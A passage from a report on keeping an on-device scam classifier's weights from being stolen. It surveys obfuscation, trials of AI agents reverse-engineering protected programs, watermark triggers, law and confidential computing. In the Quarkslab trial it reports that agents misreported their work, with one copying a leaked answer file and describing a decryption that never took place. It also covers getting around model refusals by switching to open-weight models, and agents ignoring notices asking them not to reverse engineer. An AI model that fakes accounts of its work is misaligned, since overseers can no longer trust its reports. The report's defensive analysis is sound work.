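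Quarkslab also advises developers to make the app return a believable wrong answer when it detects an attacker, and never to let it crash, so that the attacker doesn't know anything went wrong. This would be dangerous for a scam classifier, because if the check made a mistake on an honest customer's phone, the app would silently stop recognising scams. The invented company would do better to show an error and ask the customer to contact support, even though an attacker would see the same message.

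Such mistakes can easily outnumber real detections. Suppose a check wrongly reacts to one customer in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual phone or an accessibility tool. Among the company's 100,000 customers, that is 100 false alarms. If 20 customers are inspecting the app and the check catches them all, five out of six alarms are false.

The checks can look suspicious. Quarkslab's checks read files, test permissions and trigger system signals, all in code that hides its purpose. AI agents that examined them repeatedly reported malware. Antivirus software on a customer's computer could make the same mistake. Checks also need maintenance, because a new phone or operating system version can change the details they rely on. Each check usually takes little computing time, but the company has to test it on many devices before every release.

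### Why a hardened loader still exposes the weights

Even an obfuscated loader eventually places a decrypted model in memory for the runtime. An attacker can ignore the loader and search memory for the model, as Sun and colleagues did. Someone who only wants to use the classifier can call the app's own functions, as Ren and colleagues' tool does, and the hardened loader will decrypt the model for them.

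Spence and colleagues assume that the attacker has full control of the computer, and write that no local scheme can stop them from eventually seeing whatever the processor must run. Their suite is meant to reduce how much of a program is visible at once. It decrypts the program one small block at a time, limits how many blocks stay decrypted, and encrypts idle ones again. A single copy of the memory then captures only part of the program, but an attacker who keeps watching collects more of it over time.

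The same method would protect a classifier less well. A program may run for days without using some of its code, but an image network normally uses all its layers on every picture. If the company decrypted one layer at a time, an attacker who watched a single classification would see every layer. Decryption would also slow the app, adding about 80 milliseconds per picture to the 10 it needs for classification.

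Hardening can still make an attacker work harder to find the right moment to copy the memory and to learn how the app prepares pictures for the classifier. The owner needs a way to measure that extra work.

### Counting the attacker's time and money

The number of transformations in an app tells an owner very little. What matters is how much time and money an attacker spends to get a usable copy, including the attempts that fail:

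cost per success = spending on all attempts ÷ number of successes.

If each attempt costs $10 and one in four succeeds, a success costs $40 on average, plus the value of the attacker's time. The protection is adequate if that total is more than the copy is worth, or if the attack takes so long that the model is out of date by the time it is copied.

For decades, most of the cost of reverse engineering an app was skilled people's wages. AI agents now do much of that work. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free project that connects coding agents to professional decompilers and has over 200,000 stars on GitHub. A test that uses only human attackers would therefore overstate how long an app's protection lasts.

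### Elastic's trial: a password behind Tigress

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports a trial from April 2026. Elastic's engineers wrote a small program that accepts one eight-character password and protected it with different settings of Tigress, an obfuscator that researchers often use. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the password through static analysis, which meant it could examine the program in a decompiler but couldn't run it.

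Two of the 22 runs hung. The model solved eight of the remaining 20, including the unprotected control:

| Protection | Targets solved |
|---|---:|
| None (control) | 1 of 1 |
| One transformation | 4 of 6 |
| Two transformations | 3 of 6 |
| Heaviest combinations | 0 of 7 |

The control cost $0.43 and took less than two minutes. Flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic and virtualization, each used alone, did not stop the model, though virtualization raised the cost to $6.00. The model's two failures involved a method that stores code in an encrypted intermediate form and generates machine code only when the program runs. The model identified how this method worked but couldn't recover the numbers needed to calculate the password.

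The engineers then repeated six of the solved cases with Tigress's most aggressive settings, and the model solved all six. The cost of solving one case, which combined flattening with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, rose from $1.47 to $6.60, and the time rose from eight minutes to almost 35. The cost fell from $6.00 to $5.07 for the case that used only virtualization, and from $0.43 to $0.36 for the unchanged control. With only one run per setting, differences of this size may be due to chance.

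The failures on the heaviest combinations are also weaker evidence of protection than they seem. A second copy of the model supervised the trial and stopped ten of the 12 unsuccessful runs because it judged them hopeless, after each had cost roughly $2 to $6. Elastic's engineers think the model might have solved more with a larger budget and some guidance, and an attacker who hopes to earn $200,000 from a stolen classifier would be willing to spend more than $6.

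Elastic, which sells security software, wants to analyse large numbers of malicious programs cheaply. A few extra dollars per program therefore matter a great deal to the firm, and it concludes that heavy obfuscation still works against large-scale automated analysis.

The engineers also used Claude to write new obfuscation methods aimed at AI agents. One scattered the password check across 20 of 3,000 similar-looking functions. Claude solved the first version of this method for $2.56 but failed on the second after spending $8.83. Another method buried the program under 100,000 layers of encryption. Running the program removes them in about 55 milliseconds, but Claude was limited to static analysis and reached the trial's $10 limit. The engineers had only a week for the whole project, so AI has also made new defences faster to build. But an attacker with the app on a phone can run it, and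 Elastic expects defences that rely on attackers using only static analysis to weaken.

### Quarkslab's trial: agents that went around the protection

In August 2026, Quarkslab published a trial in which agents could also emulate and debug programs. Its engineers hid text in programs for Arm processors, the kind that phones use, and asked Claude to recover it. They used Opus 4.6 for most sessions and Opus 5 for later ones. The harder of the two targets contained six pieces of text encrypted with AES. The protections included flattening, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic.

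The agents rarely tried to untangle the protected code. They found the encrypted data and the code that decoded it, copied that code into a program of their own, and ran it. When this didn't work, they ran the original in an emulator. Quarkslab writes, "We never caught it defeating a protection," but the agents did recover the hidden text. Recovering it from protected code took about 45 minutes on average, so Quarkslab limited each session to 80 minutes.

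In some sessions, the agents reported work they had not done. One agent found a file of correct answers that the engineers had left in its workspace, and returned those answers with a fluent description of an AES decryption that never took place. Others delivered scripts that supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. One of these agents had noticed that a long mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression, like the one above that always equals 12, didn't depend on its variable x, and had calculated the constant instead of emulating the program.

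Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation isn't broken, because the agents never undid it and had to take a longer route. Quarkslab sells protection, so this conclusion serves its interests, and a customer who wanted to keep the text secret would see the result differently. The company calls the trial exploratory and gives no success rate for each protection, so the trial can't show which ones are worth buying. Both trials used older models than those now available.

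### Comparisons with people, and larger programs

Academic tests give a better idea of how capable the agents are. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) tested nine models on two small programs that human analysts had studied in an earlier experiment. Each program had seven points to understand, and each model attempted each program five times using only static analysis. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did well enough to rule out being more than one point worse than the top group of humans. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights. The programs used custom protocols and encryption, but the paper doesn't describe any code obfuscation in them.

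Large programs are still a problem for language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The strongest agents in this study worked by reading large parts of a program and rarely going back. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a limit of one million tokens and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, were too long even in decompiled form. A large app therefore has some accidental protection, but an agent that can tell which part matters doesn't need to read the rest.

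Nishizaka and colleagues tested three agents on 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking contests, most of which had some protection. With up to three attempts per puzzle, the agents solved 58% to 79% of them. When a program unpacked itself in memory, agents copied the unpacked code, much as an attacker might copy a decrypted model. Misleading clues were more effective. In one puzzle, several agents solved a decoy function that the program never runs. Another program was so hard to debug that every agent failed, as did every human team in the original contest.

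Reasoning already helped older models with heavy obfuscation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested models on code obfuscated with six transformations at once. By its measure, DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, preserved 63% of the code's meaning, while two smaller models specialised in analysing compiled code preserved 58% and 55%.

The largest test of current models is SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues built from 19 unpublished programs. The programs average nearly 17,000 lines of code and cover network protocols, games, file formats, simulated malware and device firmware. The researchers compiled them into 262 versions, each with six tasks that a computer can grade.

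Of the 262 versions, 128 have no added protection, six are firmware versions with defences of their own, and 128 carry the protection suite. The suite encrypts the program, checks for debuggers and tampering, and virtualizes only the loader, which is the code that unlocks the program. An agent that gets past the suite therefore finds code that is easier to read. This makes the versions with the suite similar to an app with a hardened loader.

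In the public tests, protection lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10 points, to 5.73. *SRE Bench* (2026), Vals AI's results page for the benchmark, reports that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agents never solved. The page predates the Astra results.

Spence and colleagues also report tests inside OpenAI and Anthropic, with the models' cybersecurity restrictions switched off and no spending limit:

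| Model | All six tasks solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |

Excluding the firmware, Astra solved 88.7% of the unprotected versions in one attempt. With protection, it solved between 82.8% and 90.6%, depending on the setting. Opus 5.5 solved 85.2% without protection and between 70.3% and 87.5% with it. Based on the costs in the paper, an Astra attempt cost about $16 on average, enough to pay the $145,000-a-year engineer in the earlier example for roughly 14 minutes.

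The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies whose models did best helped create the benchmark. But the scoring is automatic and the programs are private, which makes it hard for a model to do well from memory. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it gave a similar reason for testing the model on new benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models.

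### When the AI company refuses

AI companies' restrictions on how customers use their models can also protect app owners. In the public SRE-Bench tests, only 181 of Astra's 262 runs produced a gradable result, largely because the model refused on safety grounds. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reported in November that people using Claude and OpenAI's Codex to modify their own devices were getting refusals, and that some had lost access to their accounts.

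An owner shouldn't rely on these refusals. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Koebler says that the blocks are mostly accidental and that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". Reverse engineering has legitimate uses, such as examining malware or repairing a device that its manufacturer has abandoned. If OpenAI fixes the blocks, app owners will lose this protection.

People can also switch to open-weight models, as some of Koebler's sources are doing. These models run on the user's own computer, so no company can refuse a request. The open-weight models tested in SRE-Bench were much weaker on protected programs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.08 out of six, and GLM-5.2 scored zero. But the benchmark didn't include Kimi K3, which matched the top humans in Doria and colleagues' test. Refusals may delay some attackers for now, but a company that needs 12 months of secrecy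 has to assume that open-weight models will improve in that time.

Spence and colleagues put notices in the protected programs to ask AI systems not to reverse engineer them. Capable agents recognised at once that the notices did nothing, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

### Is obfuscation now pointless?

In early 2026, one of Quarkslab's customers told the company that obfuscation was finished because of AI. The strongest evidence for this is Astra's result on SRE-Bench, where 44 kinds of protection lowered the model's score by a tenth of a point, even though more than half of them had no public implementation. The speed of improvement also supports the claim. In the public tests, Fable 5.1 solved almost none of the tasks behind the same protection, but within months Opus 5.5, running without restrictions, solved most of them.

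Quarkslab replies that obfuscation was never a guarantee but still multiplies the attacker's cost. SRE-Bench supports this too. With Astra, each point on a protected program cost 1.5 times as much as on an unprotected one. The factor was 3.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and between 9 and 35 with most weaker models.

Both sides are partly right, but protection multiplies a very small cost. At Astra's average prices, all six tasks cost about $13 on an unprotected program and $19 on a protected one. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they cost about $39 and $134. Someone analysing 10,000 apps would pay more than $60,000 extra even with Astra, and might well choose easier targets, but a competitor who wants the scam classifier would pay $6 extra. Even a 35-fold increase would raise the $13 cost to only $455.

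Obfuscation therefore still protects against attackers who target many apps, have little money or use weak models, but it doesn't stop a determined competitor with access to a strong model. Some of the remaining effort is human work, such as preparing a phone, passing attestation and checking the results, which none of these tests measured.

### From passwords to weights

None of these trials asked an agent to steal a classifier, and a hidden password differs from 4 million weights in several ways.

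A thief only has to copy the weights, whereas the model had to work out a calculation and reverse it to find Elastic's password. Weights are also easier to spot than a password of a few bytes, because they occupy a large block of memory, often in a known file format. LiteRT's source code is public, which helps an agent recognise the code it is examining. Spence and colleagues tested this effect by changing only about 200 lines of a well-known compression program. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it every time for about $2, compared with about $31 for a private program that did similar work.

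A thief can easily check a copied model by giving the same 100 pictures to the copy and to the app. Defenders therefore lose much of the benefit that Quarkslab sees in agents that stop at a plausible answer. The check also helps an attacker who makes several attempts, because comparing the scores would reveal which copies are right. Without such a check, someone attacking a real program might not know which solution to trust. Astra produced both right and wrong solutions for 69 of the 262 SRE-Bench versions.

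Other differences favour the company. An agent can't guess a missing layer the way it can guess the end of a sentence from its beginning. Static analysis of the installation package also wouldn't recover the model, because the company's server holds the key. An attacker would have to run the app on a device that passes attestation, and then work with the weights in whatever form the runtime has given them. The company can therefore learn more from Elastic's results about its code for preparing pictures than about its weights.

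Quarkslab's tests apply most directly to the company's list of scam phrases, because both involve hidden text. The company wanted to keep each version secret for a week. Quarkslab's agents needed about 45 minutes on average to recover protected text, so obfuscation alone is unlikely to meet that goal.

### A test plan

Since no published test covers its case, the company has to run one. The weaknesses of the published trials suggest how:

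1. **Describe the attacker.** The company assumes a competitor with an engineer, a phone and a PC that they fully control, the usual debugging tools, and the strongest AI agent available. The attacker knows that the app uses LiteRT. The company also hires a human specialist for one attempt, in case people find a route that agents miss.
2. **Define success before starting.** A stolen copy must give the same label as the app on at least 990 of 1,000 new pictures. A script makes the comparison. The attacker's own report doesn't count, because agents may describe work they haven't done.
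3. **Set a budget.** Each trial may use up to $100 of AI time and one day. A failure then means "not for $100", and the company doesn't treat it as proof of safety.
4. **Include an unprotected control.** The company builds three versions with the same classifier. One has no protection, one has the encryption and disguise it already uses, and one adds hardening. If agents fail on the unprotected version, the test itself is faulty.
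5. **Use a model that it can afford to lose.** The network has the same structure as the real one, but the company trains it on harmless public pictures. Its real weights then never reach a tester or an AI provider.
6. **Start every trial afresh.** The workspace must contain no answers and no notes from earlier trials. The test also needs weights that have never been public. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, found that models could recite the answers to some public contest puzzles from their descriptions alone.
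7. **Repeat each trial ten times.** If an agent fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because ten failures at that rate happen 5% of the time. After one failure, it could be as high as 95%.
8. **Run the test again for each major release and each new leading model.** A result from an older model says little about the next one, as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 show.

Choosing a budget is difficult because the evidence conflicts on how much extra money or effort helps. Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models on 88 puzzles and found that agents mostly failed to understand the code, and that more money or effort helped few of them. On SRE-Bench, however, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting from medium to maximum increased its success rate from 5.8% to 55.8%. An owner should test at the highest setting, since a thief can use it too.

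### What the invented company decides

The company runs the plan with the following invented results:

| Version | Successes in 10 trials | AI spending on all trials | Spending per success | Typical time per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 10 | $40 | $4 | 10 minutes |
| Encryption and disguise | 9 | $180 | $20 | 1 hour |
| Encryption, disguise and hardening | 7 | $350 | $50 | 3 hours |

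Hardening makes theft two and a half times as expensive, but the AI still costs the thief only $50. Even if the competitor's engineer spent a full month setting up the attack, which would cost about $12,000, theft would be worth far more than it cost. The company therefore turns down a commercial hardening product priced at $15,000 a year, more than the $12,000 a year it still expects to lose to theft.

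The company keeps the measures that take the least effort. Its build script removes the names of functions and variables from the app. On SRE-Bench, removing names did not change Astra's score, but it cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. The company also flattens the loader's code and mixes the result of a tamper check into the file key. If decryption fails, the app shows an error and a support address. The company leaves out emulator checks on phones because app attestation already does much of the same checking, and debugger checks on desktops because too many honest customers run developer tools.

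These measures cost $500 a year to maintain, and the yearly test costs about $600. The company guesses that the measures will discourage a few of the less determined thieves and lower the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 5%, which would cut the expected loss from $12,000 to $10,000.

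## Preparing for a leaked model

In the invented company's own test, stealing a working copy of its classifier cost about $50 in AI time. The company can't undo a theft, but it can prepare to recognise a stolen copy and make it less useful.

### Planted responses

A watermark is a hidden feature that identifies a copy. The most practical kind for a classifier is a planted response. The owner trains the model to give a particular wrong answer to any picture that contains a secret pattern, called a trigger, such as a small coloured square in one corner. To check a suspicious product, the owner submits pictures with the trigger and sees whether the product gives that wrong answer. This works even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model.

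An attacker can also exploit a planted response. If the scam classifier labeled every picture with the square "harmless", a scammer who discovered this could add the square to every forged receipt. The company should plant the opposite error, so that a harmless picture with the square sets off a warning and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it only to cause false alarms.

### How THEMIS marks a finished model

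Owners normally plant responses during training. *THEMIS* describes a tool that marks finished Android models instead. Its designers want app stores to run it for developers who lack the expertise. The tool works in four steps:

1. It unpacks the app and copies the model. If the model is encrypted, the tool runs the app and takes the decrypted version from memory.
2. It rebuilds the model as an editable file, because LiteRT's format is meant for running models and not for changing them.
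3. It calculates new weights for the last layer so that pictures with the trigger get the planted answer.
4. It puts the marked model back and rebuilds the app.

For step 3, the tool needs example pictures. If it has no list of the model's categories, it takes AI-generated pictures from a public collection, sorts them by the model's own answers and uses them to make new examples. It then adds the trigger to pictures from one category and swaps two of each picture's scores, so that the planted category comes out on top. Finally, it solves for the weights that come closest to producing the swapped scores:

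W′ = F⁺(S′ − b)

F holds the features that enter the last layer, S′ the swapped scores and b the biases. F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, and multiplying by it works like dividing by F even when no exact solution exists. The calculation needs no retraining, but it uses only pictures with the trigger, so someone has to measure how the model classifies ordinary pictures with the new weights.

The designers did this with three image networks and four sets of pictures. Without label data, the networks gave the planted answer for an average of 85% of the trigger pictures, but they lost between 3.5 and 12.76 percentage points of accuracy. A MobileNet that recognised traffic signs lost the most, falling from 88.06% to 75.30%. With the full training data, no network lost more than one point.

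The team then tried THEMIS on 403 apps from Google Play and marked the models in 327 (81%). The other apps either resisted rebuilding or used decryption functions that the tool didn't recognise. THEMIS extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models in the sample, compared with seven for Sun and colleagues' method.

The invented company has its own training pictures, so it can plant a response during training and has no need for THEMIS.

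### The chance of a false match

An unrelated classifier will sometimes give the planted answer by accident. Suppose the company tests a rival app with n trigger pictures, and an unrelated classifier would raise a warning on each with probability p. The chance of at least m matches is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n.

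THEMIS counts a model as a copy if it gives the planted answer to at least 40% of the trigger pictures. With 20 pictures, that means eight matches. An unrelated classifier that gives the planted answer to each picture 10% of the time would reach eight matches about once in 2,400 tests, which is too often for a company that scans thousands of apps. It would reach 12 only about once in 17 million. A true copy that responds to each trigger 80% of the time would still reach 12 in 99% of tests, so the company chooses 12 as its threshold.

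The result depends heavily on p. A rival classifier that raises a warning on half of all unusual pictures would reach 12 matches 25% of the time. The formula also holds only if the answers are independent. If coloured squares happen to trigger a rival's classifier, it will raise a warning on all 20 pictures. The company should therefore measure p on several unrelated scam classifiers. It should also submit the same pictures without the square to see whether the square causes the warnings.

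### How a thief can remove the evidence

Converting the model to another format changes its hash and removes any names or notes in the file. A planted response usually survives, because the converted model gives the same answers. A mark hidden in the order or scale of the weights may not survive the harmless swaps and rescalings described earlier.

**Retraining.** A thief can train the copy further on new pictures until the trigger stops working. THEMIS didn't test this, arguing that models in LiteRT's format can't be retrained. But step 2 of its method makes such a model editable, and the conversion tools described earlier restore the functions that training needs. THEMIS did test surrogates trained on a marked model's answers. With its own marking method and full training data, 83% to 94% of trigger pictures still got the planted answer. That is surprisingly high, because a surrogate trained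 only on ordinary pictures has no examples of the trigger to learn from. An owner should repeat the test before relying on this result.

A thief can wrap the model in code without changing the model itself. Code that crops or blurs each picture may destroy a small square in it. The thief could also run a second classifier and show a warning only when both agree, which would suppress the company's planted false alarms.

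A thief might plant their own trigger in the model and claim to be the original owner. To prepare for this, the company can deposit a hash of its trigger pictures with a lawyer before each release.

### A different mark for each customer

The company could mark each customer's copy differently so that it could tell whose copy leaked. For example, it could choose 17 groups of weights and move each group slightly up or down. This gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, enough for the company's 100,000 customers.

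The company needs the stolen weights to read these marks, and a surrogate wouldn't contain the marks. Two customers who compare their copies can see where the weights differ and scramble the values there. The company would also need to prepare 100,000 different 4 MB files, or 400 GB, for each release. It couldn't save space by sending everyone the same file with a small personal correction, because a thief would keep the uncorrected version. A correct match identifies only an account, which a thief may have opened under a false name.

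Individual marks also conflict with the kind of openness Meta offers, which lets customers check that everyone receives the same model. The invented company decides not to use such marks. A company that licenses its model to a dozen developers has more reason to use them, because it needs only four marks and knows each customer's legal name.

### When new weights help

Evaders want to practise on the version that victims are running, so releasing a new model makes a stolen copy less useful, but only if the new version makes different mistakes. Suppose an evader has 100 forged receipts that get past the current classifier. If the company retrains from the same public base model on nearly the same pictures, 85 of the receipts might get past the new version too. Chrome's older phishing filter was still vulnerable in 2023 to a technique published in 2016.

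Before a release, the company can run its saved evasive pictures through the new version to measure how many get through. If too many do, it can add altered pictures to the training set or start from a different base model. Reordering or rescaling the weights would not help.

Replacing the model limits how long a competitor's copy stays up to date, but someone who has extracted one version can probably extract the next with the same tools.

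### Signs that evasion has begun

The company's server can receive counts, as Meta's does, without seeing customers' pictures. A scammer can stop a test phone from reporting, but victims' phones will keep sending unaltered counts.

Suppose the company normally receives 40 reports of missed scams a week. If the reports are independent, the weekly count typically varies by about √40, or 6.3, and chance alone would produce 60 or more in a week less than once in five years. The company therefore investigates when the weekly count reaches 60. Real reports come in clusters, for instance after a news story, so it also checks whether the reported pictures resemble each other.

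The app can also count scores between 0.7 and 0.8, just below the warning threshold. Someone who alters a picture only until the warning disappears will often end up in this range. An evader with the true weights can push the score much lower, so a normal count doesn't rule out evasion.

### Trade secrets and lawful reverse engineering

Model owners depend heavily on trade secret law. Written Description (2025), a patent law blog, explains that this law suits weights because they are easy to keep secret, and because the protection can outlast a patent and doesn't require publication. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* adds that other intellectual property law gives AI technology relatively little protection.

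In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has value because others can't readily obtain it by proper means (18 U.S.C. § 1839). According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the weights of leading AI models comfortably qualify. A classifier that ships to 100,000 people has a weaker claim to protection. The invented company's encryption helps show that it took reasonable measures, but a defendant could point to the company's own $50 test as evidence that the weights are easy to obtain.

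The same section excludes reverse engineering from "improper means". A former employee who takes the model from the build server has probably broken the law, but a competitor who buys the app and extracts the weights may not have.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) is similar. Article 3 permits "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available, or that someone lawfully possesses without a valid duty to limit what they learn. Under Recital 16, a contract can override this permission, although other laws may limit such contracts.

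Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that owners can publish error rates without exposing trade secrets, and that courts and regulators shouldn't accept secrecy claims at face value.

### Contracts, copyright and encryption

American courts have enforced licence terms that forbid reverse engineering, but a contract binds only the people who accepted it. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy warns that some precedents could turn a breach of such terms into trade secret theft, which would extend liability to people who never accepted them. Hrdy argues that the federal trade secret act overrides state law here because it treats reverse engineering as lawful. However, § 1838 of the act generally preserves state remedies for trade secret theft, which is an obstacle to her argument.

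The EU gives users more rights. Its Software Directive (2009/24) lets a lawful user study how a program works, and decompile it when this is indispensable for making other software work with it. Contract terms that take these rights away are void. But the user can't use information from decompiling to build a program substantially similar in its expression to the original.

Copyright clearly protects the company's original app code, so a thief who wraps that code has copied a protected work. However, neither the American statute nor the directive mentions model weights. American law protects "original works of authorship" and requires a human author, while the directive requires the author's "own intellectual creation". People choose the training examples and settings, but a program sets the weights, so an owner shouldn't count on copyright in them.

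Copyright protects even less against a surrogate. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, questions whether training on an AI model's outputs infringes copyright if nobody owns copyright in those outputs. A single label such as "scam" is also too short to be copyrighted. Trade secret law may not cover this kind of copying either. In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, alleging that extracting data from its AI system was trade secret theft and breach of contract. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presents the case as a test of whether such copying is lawful reverse engineering. By late October 2025, Doximity had bought Pathway and was the only remaining defendant.

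Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, with exceptions for purposes such as compatibility and security testing. If the weights have no copyright, breaking their encryption may fall outside the section, unless doing so also unlocks copyrighted code. Courts don't always accept broad uses of the section. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed Google's § 1201 suit over scraping of its search results, though Google could refile. In the EU, the Copyright Directive (2001/29) prohibits bypassing protection on most works, while the Software Directive targets people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, tools for breaking the protection on programs.

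### What happens when reverse engineering is cheap

The law could permit reverse engineering partly because it was hard. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) showed in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that the economic effects of reverse engineering depend on how much it costs and how long it takes. A slow, expensive process gives the original maker time to recover its investment.

*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law could once rely on the difficulty of reverse engineering to separate permissible study from impermissible copying, and that AI agents have removed this safeguard. The paper covers trade secrets, copyright, § 1201, contracts and the main US computer crime statute. It also discusses who has bypassed a protection when a user gives an AI agent a goal and the agent chooses the method. It describes four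 possible legal responses without choosing one.

A recent case in *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) illustrates their concern. A developer reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven Adobe applications, supposedly without copying Adobe's code. Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code the model wrote.

An AI-generated review on the website Pith objects that Mandel and colleagues' evidence consists mainly of selected successes, some of which took months of work or considerable human skill. Lawyers had already disagreed about how well the courts were coping. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) describes courts as struggling, whereas Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Secret Formula* (2025) says the few courts to face the issue had largely fitted it into existing law.

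Mandel and colleagues' argument is stronger for classifiers than the objection suggests. Sun and colleagues recovered models with simple tools in 2020, before AI agents could help. The invented company therefore treats a lawsuit as a possible remedy after a leak and doesn't rely on the law to prevent leaks.

### The company's response sequence

The company writes down what it will do from the first suspicion to the replacement:

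1. **Day 1: save the evidence.** Staff buy the suspicious app in the normal way and keep the receipt, the installation package and its hash. If the warning sign was a rise in missed scams, they save the reported pictures that customers agree to share.
2. **Day 2: test for a copy.** They submit 20 pictures with the trigger and the same 20 without it. Twelve matches with the trigger, and few without, justify further action. Fewer matches don't clear the rival, since a thief may have removed the mark. The rival could record the test pictures, so the company keeps a second set with a different trigger for use in court.
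3. **Day 3: choose the legal claim.** If the rival has copied the app's code, a lawyer sends the app store a copyright notice. If only the weights match, the lawyer first finds out how the rival got them, because the trade secret claim depends on it. If the company has found evasion but no copy, it skips this step.
4. **Week 1: limit the damage.** The company updates its scam-phrase list and warns customers about the current trick.
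5. **Weeks 1 to 3: train a replacement.** The new version must catch at least 80% of a set of evasive pictures kept out of training, without raising more false alarms than the old one. It gets new triggers and a new file key.
6. **Week 3: release it.** The server stops issuing keys for the old version, and the app prompts customers who already have one to update. Staff watch the missed-scam reports for another four weeks.

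If evasion costs $5,000 a week and has an 80% chance of happening each year, finishing in three weeks instead of four saves an expected $4,000 a year. The triggers, the monitoring and an annual rehearsal cost $2,000. The company doesn't lower its $10,000 estimate of the expected loss from stolen weights, because a competitor who removes the mark or operates abroad may never be held accountable for the theft.

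## Moving the classifier to a server

Despite its protections, the hypothetical company's classifier still runs on devices that a thief can control. If the company ran it on a server instead, the app would upload each picture and receive a label. Device holders would have only black-box access, and no debugger or AI agent on the phone could reach the weights.

A server also lets the owner limit how many queries each account can make, and nobody can reset the count by reinstalling the app. A competitor can still get around the limit by opening several accounts.

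The server can log requests and refuse suspicious ones. An evader who alters a forged receipt until the warning disappears has to submit many nearly identical pictures. The server could compare them using a hash that changes little after small edits, such as Apple's NeuralHash, and block any account that submits 20 versions of one picture. Running the classifier on a server also lets the company correct a mistake for every customer at once.

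Moving the classifier to a server does not require a TEE. To get the weights themselves, a thief would have to break into the server or bribe someone who runs it.

### What an ordinary server costs

The biggest drawback is that users lose privacy, because the company can read every picture it receives. When Apple began sending some AI requests from its devices to servers, it wrote in *Private Cloud Compute* that the traditional cloud security model "isn't a viable starting point" for the privacy its users expected.

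Customers also wait longer. Suppose the app uploads a compressed 20 KB copy of each picture over a 10-megabit connection. The upload takes 16 milliseconds, the network round trip takes 60 milliseconds and the classification takes 10 milliseconds, for a total of 86 milliseconds instead of 10 on the device. Most people wouldn't notice the delay. Without a connection, however, they would get no warning.

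Computing is cheap for such a small model. At 10 milliseconds per picture, one processor core could classify 2 million pictures a day in less than six hours. The company would spend more on a backup server, maintenance and staff to respond to failures than on computing.

If the company rents the server, the cloud host's administrators can read its memory, including the weights. Confidential computing, which runs server workloads inside TEEs, is meant to prevent this and can also hide customers' pictures from the company.

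### Confidential computing step by step

The usual server TEE is a confidential virtual machine, which runs a whole operating system in memory that the host's hypervisor isn't supposed to be able to read. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel now intends to replace its older SGX with TDX, though the company had said it had no plans to drop SGX from its main server chips.

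Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last revised in October 2026, describes a working system in detail. It runs AI features such as message summaries on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs). A model owner could adapt it to protect a classifier as follows:

1. **Measured start-up.** AMD's security processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and first files. Those files contain the expected hash of the next layer of software and check it before it runs. If someone changes a layer, either the recorded hash changes or start-up fails.
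2. **Attestation.** The virtual machine creates a new key pair. The security processor then signs a report with a key specific to that chip. The report covers the start-up hash, the firmware versions, the new public key and a random number from whoever asked for the report. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
3. **Release of the model key.** The owner's key server checks AMD's signature and compares the start-up hash with that of its own software. If they match, it encrypts the model's file key with the virtual machine's public key.
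4. **Encrypted memory.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The processor encrypts whatever the machine writes to main memory, and a table of page owners stops the hypervisor from altering or swapping that memory.
5. **Protected accelerator.** If the model needs a GPU, the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report of its own and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. It shuts down if they don't match. Otherwise it opens an encrypted channel and sends the weights and the picture.
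6. **Encrypted reply.** The customer's phone makes its own attestation check before it uploads the picture. The virtual machine encrypts the label with a key that only it and the phone hold.

The weights have to be loaded after the virtual machine has started. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that the processor needs the initial software unencrypted to start it, so that software can't be secret. But it can be a minimal program that fetches encrypted material once it is running.

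### GPUs and the overhead of protection

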